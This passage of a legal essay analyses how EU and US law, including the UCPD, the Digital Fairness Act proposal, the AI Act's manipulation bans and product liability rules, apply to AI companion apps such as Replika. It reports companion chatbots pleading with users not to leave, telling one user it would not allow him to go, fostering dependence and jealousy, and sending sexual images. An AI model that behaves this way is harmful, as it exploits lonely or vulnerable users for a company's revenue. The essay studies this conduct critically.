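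Boine objects that in July 2025 Replika's Google Play page still carried a user's quote about how thinking over one's life "can be therapeutic". This is a weaker example than the Facebook adverts, because the claim is much milder and may well be true.

Whether medical device law applies to an app that people use as therapy depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer states. In a co-written article, Gennari argues that regulators should instead look at how a companion functions.

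### The US complaint

The Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed their complaint on 28 January 2025. Boine's dissertation dates it to January 2024, but Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), published on 31 January, says they filed it that week.

The three groups accuse Luka of misrepresenting research, including the Stanford survey of students, and of inventing testimonials. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, some adverts displayed real people's social media handles to make invented customers look genuine. The groups also argue in their complaint that Replika's design creates dependence, through affectionate messages from the start and a sign-up survey that reveals users' psychological needs. Chow reports that Luka did not respond to *Time*'s requests for comment.

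There is no public sign that the FTC has acted against Luka. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued in 2024 that regulators should not decide which emotional responses adverts may provoke. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, but not Luka, to disclose how they profit from AI companions and how they protect minors (The Washington Times, 2025).

Boine argues that the US standard for unfairness is higher than the EU's, so if Replika's practices are unfair under US law, they should also be unfair under EU law. In the US, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, while EU law does not require injury.

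The US standard is higher in that respect, but a practice that is unfair in the US is not necessarily unfair under the UCPD, because the two laws apply different tests. Careless data security, for example, could cause serious injury without influencing any decision to buy, keep or cancel a product, so it might be unfair in the US without meeting the UCPD's general test. The inference works better for deception, because both laws depend on whether a claim would mislead an ordinary consumer about something that matters to their choice. However, the complaint relies on an FTC standard that health claims need randomised trials, and the UCPD contains no such rule.

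The difference may not matter much for Replika, since most of the alleged tactics are meant to sell subscriptions or keep people using the app. The bigger problem is that the FTC has not found a breach, so the complaint is useful evidence for a European authority but only one side's case.

### Who counts as vulnerable

The UCPD's average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Boine objects that this standard presumes a rational person, whereas research shows that people have biases companies can easily exploit. The Court of Justice has since moved some way towards her view, accepting in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

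The directive also protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a company could foresee that its practice would distort such a group's behaviour, authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. This clearly covers children and people with serious depression. The Commission's guidance treats the list as open to other kinds of vulnerability, so loneliness might count even though it is not an infirmity. Authorities can also judge a practice by its effect on an average member of any group the company targets. Since Luka aimed adverts at lonely people, an authority could ask how the average lonely person would react.

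### Freedom to leave

Boine thinks these categories are too narrow for AI companions. Her argument has five steps:

1. Therapists have power over their patients, which is why many jurisdictions prohibit them from dating patients.
2. A companion can act as both therapist and lover, on behalf of a company that profits from the relationship.
3. Anyone would be vulnerable in such a relationship.
4. A user who falls in love or becomes dependent may not be free to leave, especially when the product is meant to keep them attached.
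5. Agreeing freely to start the relationship therefore does not guarantee freedom later, so perhaps the law should not let people enter it.

Boine presents the last step as a question rather than a firm proposal.

The comparison with therapy is convincing. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, the family law scholar says that therapists follow a foundational rule of not mixing mental health treatment with romance, sex or even friendship, and that chatbots often do mix them. Kuyda has pointed out that people also fall in love with human therapists and nobody can prevent it. Boine replies that therapists are not supposed to encourage those feelings or send patients sexual material.

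The claim that anyone would be vulnerable is too strong. The 21-day trial found no overall harm, and the Paradot user cut back without much apparent trouble. More plausibly, some people become dependent and cannot tell in advance that they will. Some users certainly suffer serious consequences. One wrote on Reddit that he could not date women because his Replika got jealous, and Figueroa mentions a husband who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. But these cases do not show that the users were unable to stop.

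The main objection to Boine's argument is that adults are entitled to take emotional risks. People enter marriages and religious communities that are very painful to leave, and the law still gives weight to their consent. Some people also benefit from AI companions, as Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys note in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*. Keeping adults away from companions would take away that benefit to protect a minority of unknown size.

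The best reply is to let adults start these relationships but protect their freedom to end them, as most legal systems do with marriage by allowing divorce. A human partner who begs someone to stay has feelings at stake, but a company is protecting revenue and can test which plea works best on millions of people. Stopping it from interfering with a user's decision to leave is hardly paternalistic, since the user has already made that decision. In practice, this would mean neutral goodbyes and simple cancellation. It would not help someone who stays out of love, without pressure from the app, but Boine's evidence is too thin to justify restricting every adult for that person's sake.

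A stronger option is to make companies fiduciaries, which would require them to put users' interests ahead of their own, as therapists and lawyers must. Groups such as the Young People's Alliance want the US Congress to consider this. Boine discussed fiduciaries in a June 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast, which also covered why AI policy should distinguish technical alignment from incentives and social harms. The distinction matters here because a companion that does what its developer intends could still harm users if the developer aims to keep them subscribed.

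### The Digital Fairness Act

In the revision, Boine recommends including rules on AI companions in the Digital Fairness Act, which was still planned at the time. The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keep the substance of the old rules and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital services. A separate proposal in the same package concerns cross-border enforcement. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, so the UCPD remains in force.

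The proposal includes new bans on manipulative design and rules on addictive features. *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that users would be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. This is a serious weakness in the case of AI companions, because dependent users are probably the least likely to turn off the features that sustain their attachment.

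Outright bans on manipulative designs would suit AI companions better. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would have blacklisted ten such designs. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the published proposal but think parts of it need clarification or substantial improvement.

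BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, worked with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris on a report about companions. The clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and found that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependence. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want the Digital Fairness Act to ban:

- features designed to be addictive
- personalisation that exploits users
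- the use of AI to impersonate licensed professionals

They also want clearer information in the apps. Goutbeek (2026), writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, likewise finds existing EU regulation insufficient and looks to the new act to address how companies design companions.

The report for BEUC calls the UCPD's approach outdated, while Boine sees the directive as the best tool available. Both views are reasonable, because the directive is broad enough to cover a companion that pleads with users to stay, but an authority would have to prove the likely effect on consumers for each new tactic. A specific ban on pressuring users who say goodbye would remove that burden, and regulators could check compliance by repeating the test De Freitas and colleagues ran, with a few hundred conversations per app.

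## The AI Act and liability for harm

The AI Act aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and product liability law lets victims claim compensation. In the revision, Boine finds that the AI Act offers users of AI companions very little, but she also argues that it already bans Replika.

### From the draft to the final Act

In February 2023, the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission had published it in 2021, and the member states' governments had agreed amendments in December 2022. The Commission wanted to ban AI systems that used "subliminal techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and systems that exploited people's age or disability. The first ban would probably not have covered a companion that openly begs a user to stay, because open begging is not subliminal.

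The draft's high-risk category covered certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list did not include companions. The Commission had proposed nothing on general-purpose AI, but the governments wanted some high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems that customers could use in high-risk ways.

The final Act of 2024 extended the first ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Both bans now cover harmful effects as well as aims. They include financial harm, but the harm must be "significant". The Act replaces the governments' plan for general-purpose systems with separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Companions are still not on the high-risk list.

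The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act could now apply to a companion app in four ways:

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Relevance to Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Possible, if an authority can show that significant harm is likely |
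| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | Depends on the model and who made it |
| Duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies, but Replika already tells users |
| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Only if Replika reads emotions from voices or faces, or counts as a medical device |

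The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Neither ban covers a sexual picture of a fictional adult avatar, like the one Replika sent John.

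### Does the manipulation ban cover Replika?

The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. They are not binding, as the German regulator points out in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the manipulation ban into four conditions:

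1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to the user or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

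There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the maximum. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

Boine argues that Luka meets all these conditions. As evidence of significant harm, she cites suicide attempts by Replika users after the 2023 update, the man arrested at Windsor Castle, and cases involving Chai and Character.AI.

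The first condition is easy to meet. Luka launched Replika long before the ban, but the ban also covers continued use.

Good evidence supports the second. In an earlier chapter of her dissertation, Boine worried that the word "purposefully" would excuse companies whose systems learned to manipulate by themselves. She proposed that it cover anything attributable to how a company builds and deploys its system. The Commission similarly holds that a system can break the ban even if no human intended the manipulation, for instance if it learned the technique from its training data. There is an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. Luka would struggle to use it, since De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika often answered goodbyes manipulatively.

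The third condition, a substantial distortion of behaviour, is harder to meet. In the same researchers' experiment, even the most effective reply delayed people only briefly, which hardly qualifies. A dependent user who keeps the app for months despite wanting to leave would be a much better example. The Commission allows authorities to consider the effect on particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

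Boine's argument is weakest on causation and harm. The users who suffered after the 2023 update were reacting to Luka's removal of a feature, and had not been manipulated into making a harmful decision. Boine could reply that manipulation had created the dependence that made the loss painful. An authority would then have to show that manipulative techniques, and not just the comfort of having someone to talk to, caused that dependence.

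The Windsor Castle case is closer to the wording of the ban, because the ban covers harm to other people and the Commission treats incitement to violence as significant harm. But an authority would need evidence that Replika changed the man's decision rather than merely approved of a plan he already had.

Both events also happened before February 2025, as did the deaths linked to Chai and Character.AI, so none of them could be a breach of the ban. They are still relevant because the ban covers harm that is "reasonably likely", and the Commission asks whether the company could have foreseen it. After these deaths, no companion company can credibly claim that a risk of suicide was unforeseeable. However, cases involving other apps do not show how likely such harm is with Replika, which has its own model and safeguards.

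The Commission gives two examples of companions that show how much the ban's scope depends on this evidence. The ban could cover an app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It would not cover a humanlike companion that keeps users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. For the first example, the Commission cites only the Reddit excerpts that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

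Boine also invokes the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, because Luka markets Replika to people with mental health problems. This ban does not require an authority to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. But the ban protects only people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. A long-term mental illness could count as a disability. Loneliness does not qualify, although the Commission says that exploiting loneliness may fall under the manipulation ban.

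The exploitation ban is better suited to protecting children. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. An authority would therefore have a stronger case against an app with many teenage users than against one used mainly by adults.

Boine gives good reasons to investigate Replika but does not show that it is illegal. For that, an authority would need evidence from after February 2025, such as records of users who tried to leave, gave in to the companion's pressure and became seriously ill.

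### Why Boine would drop the harm requirement

The AI Act has almost nothing between a complete ban and a simple disclosure duty. For example, a company does not have to test whether its companion creates dependence. This is why Boine can conclude that the Act offers little, even though it would let authorities ban Replika if she is right about the app. She argues that the gap exists because legislators concentrated on algorithms that make important decisions, such as those used in policing, and on the most powerful models.

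She would also make the ban easier to apply by removing the harm requirement. Manipulation, she argues, is already an injury to human dignity, and its other effects are often hard to measure. Small manipulations can also add up even if none does serious damage. Her alternative would ban AI systems that use techniques or information beyond a person's knowledge if three things are true:

- The system is likely to change the person's decision.
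- The person would not otherwise have made that decision.
- The decision serves the interests of a company operating the system.

Banning manipulative AI without requiring proof of harm would spare authorities the most difficult part of the case against Replika. But the ban could also cover an online shop that uses AI to find out which button colour increases sales. Such a broad ban would be hard to justify when fines can reach 7% of turnover, and the UCPD already prohibits many manipulative sales practices without requiring proof of harm.

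Boine's wording might also miss some of the behaviour she documented. When Replika told John that it would not allow him to leave, the pressure was visible, so an authority would have to argue that the hidden element was Luka's commercial interest or what the company knew about its users. A requirement to test companions for dependence and fix the features that cause it would fill the gap better.

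### High-risk systems and medical devices

Boine writes that companions do not qualify as high-risk. This is correct for an ordinary text chatbot, but the high-risk list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice or face. Replika offers voice and video calls, so it could become high-risk if it analysed users' tone or expressions to infer how they felt. A companion built into a toy could also be high-risk if toy safety law requires an independent assessment.

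An AI companion can also fall into the category as a medical device. Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or alleviating a disease. Manufacturers can therefore often avoid the rules by describing their products as "wellness". Gennari and co-author Palmieri want regulators to look at what the software does instead, because they think current law in the EU and the US gives patients and consumers too little protection.

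Under their approach, Luka would need clinical evidence that Replika was safe and worked as intended, and the Stanford survey of students would be weak evidence. Luka would also have to monitor the app after release and report serious incidents. Unless Replika was in the lowest-risk class of device, an independent body would have to assess it before Luka could sell it. That requirement would also make Replika a high-risk AI system from August 2028, subject to further rules on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

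Deciding which chatbots count as medical devices is difficult because people confide in general chatbots about their depression, and a company cannot control every use of its product. If any therapeutic use were enough, companies might stop their chatbots from discussing sadness at all. It would be more reasonable to look for features designed for mental health support, such as Replika's coaching on grief and its sign-up questions about mental health.

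Even the current rules leave Luka less freedom than they seem to, because authorities judge a manufacturer's intentions partly by its advertising. An advert that promises to relieve anxiety could be evidence of a medical purpose, even if the company's terms of service deny one.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Omnibus moved the deadline for a separate duty, marking AI-generated content, to 2 December 2026, as the law firm VdA explains.

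Replika told new users during set-up that they would be talking to an AI at all times, so the AI Act's disclosure duty changes little. Boine hopes it might remind companies not to make their companions seem too human, and cites an advert that called Replika "90% human-like". But a company can disclose that its chatbot is an AI without making it less humanlike. Disclosure does not prevent attachment either. Boine quotes a user who told his Replika that he knew it was a program but had feelings for it anyway.

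### Are companion models general-purpose models?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The main indicator in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is that the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) to train and can generate language, images or video. Boine finds no indication that Luka's model exceeds this threshold and concludes that the duties do not apply. She thinks Character.AI's model is probably below the threshold too.

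A common way to estimate the number of operations is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the result.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10²³ |
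|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3 times the threshold |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft, 2024) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Three-quarters of the threshold |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, 2025) | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18 times the threshold |

Replika's original model, GPT-3, was therefore already above the threshold. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth as many parameters, but its training took more than five times as many operations because Alibaba trained it on much more text.

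Crossing the threshold is also fairly cheap. An Nvidia A100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed would reach it in about 220,000 hours, at a cost of roughly $440,000 at $2 an hour. Boine quotes Character.AI's co-founder, Noam Shazeer, saying that he wanted to spend a billion or even a trillion dollars on scaling up AI, so it is hard to assume that his company's models stayed below 10²³.

Luka's 2021 model may well have been below the threshold, but there are no public figures to show whether its current model is. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is versatile enough, and one above it does not count if it can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

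If an app uses another company's model, the duties normally fall on the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. Boine suggests that Replika would have come under these rules if Luka had stayed with OpenAI and moved to GPT-4, but the duties would have fallen on OpenAI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3-8B, that would be about 6 × 10²³ operations, far more than a companion company would normally need to give a model a flirtatious personality. A company that did pass the threshold would have duties only for the changes it had made.

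A company that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it only in its own app still counts as a provider. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties would require Luka to stop its companion from pleading with users. Duties to assess and reduce serious risks generally begin when training uses 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold for general-purpose models. Boine is right that these rules do little for users, though she may be wrong about which companion models are general-purpose.

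### Compensation for harm

The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software. An existing app can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, for example by creating a hazard that the company did not foresee in its original risk assessment. Replacing a companion's model could therefore bring the app under the new directive.

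Victims need not prove fault, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and how the company presents it. Because Luka has marketed Replika for mental wellness, people can reasonably expect the app to respond safely to someone in distress.

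Boine writes that many of the harms in her case study would count as damage. Deaths and physical injuries would, but psychological damage must be medically recognised. A user could claim for developing clinical depression, but probably not for crying for a week after an update. The directive also does not cover a failed marriage or money spent on virtual gifts.

Several rules make it easier to prove a claim:

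- If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It presumes a defect if the company refuses.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A finding that a companion had broken the AI Act's manipulation ban could therefore help a victim.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

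The company can rebut each presumption. In a suicide case, it would probably point to other causes, such as earlier depression or family problems.

A company might also argue that its chatbot's words are information, not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective just because it printed harmful health advice about horseradish. The comparison with a companion is weak because a companion's main function is to generate replies for a particular user, whereas the newspaper only carried the advice.

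Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability under the directive. Boine concludes that the liability clauses of Replika and Character.AI are irrelevant to European users. This is correct for claims under the directive, but not necessarily for other claims.

Boine also points out that attachment can make people tolerate defects. Some owners of faulty robot vacuum cleaners refused a replacement because they had grown fond of their own, and companion users may excuse unsafe behaviour for the same reason. This should not weaken their legal position, because courts ask what safety people in general are entitled to expect. But attached users may be slow to complain or keep evidence, and victims normally have only three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

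In September 2022, the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue under national laws that require proof of fault. It would have given companion users limited help, because courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence only for high-risk systems. For other systems, courts would have presumed a causal link only if it was excessively difficult to prove. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as the husband who spent heavily on a virtual girlfriend, must therefore rely on consumer law or their country's ordinary liability rules.
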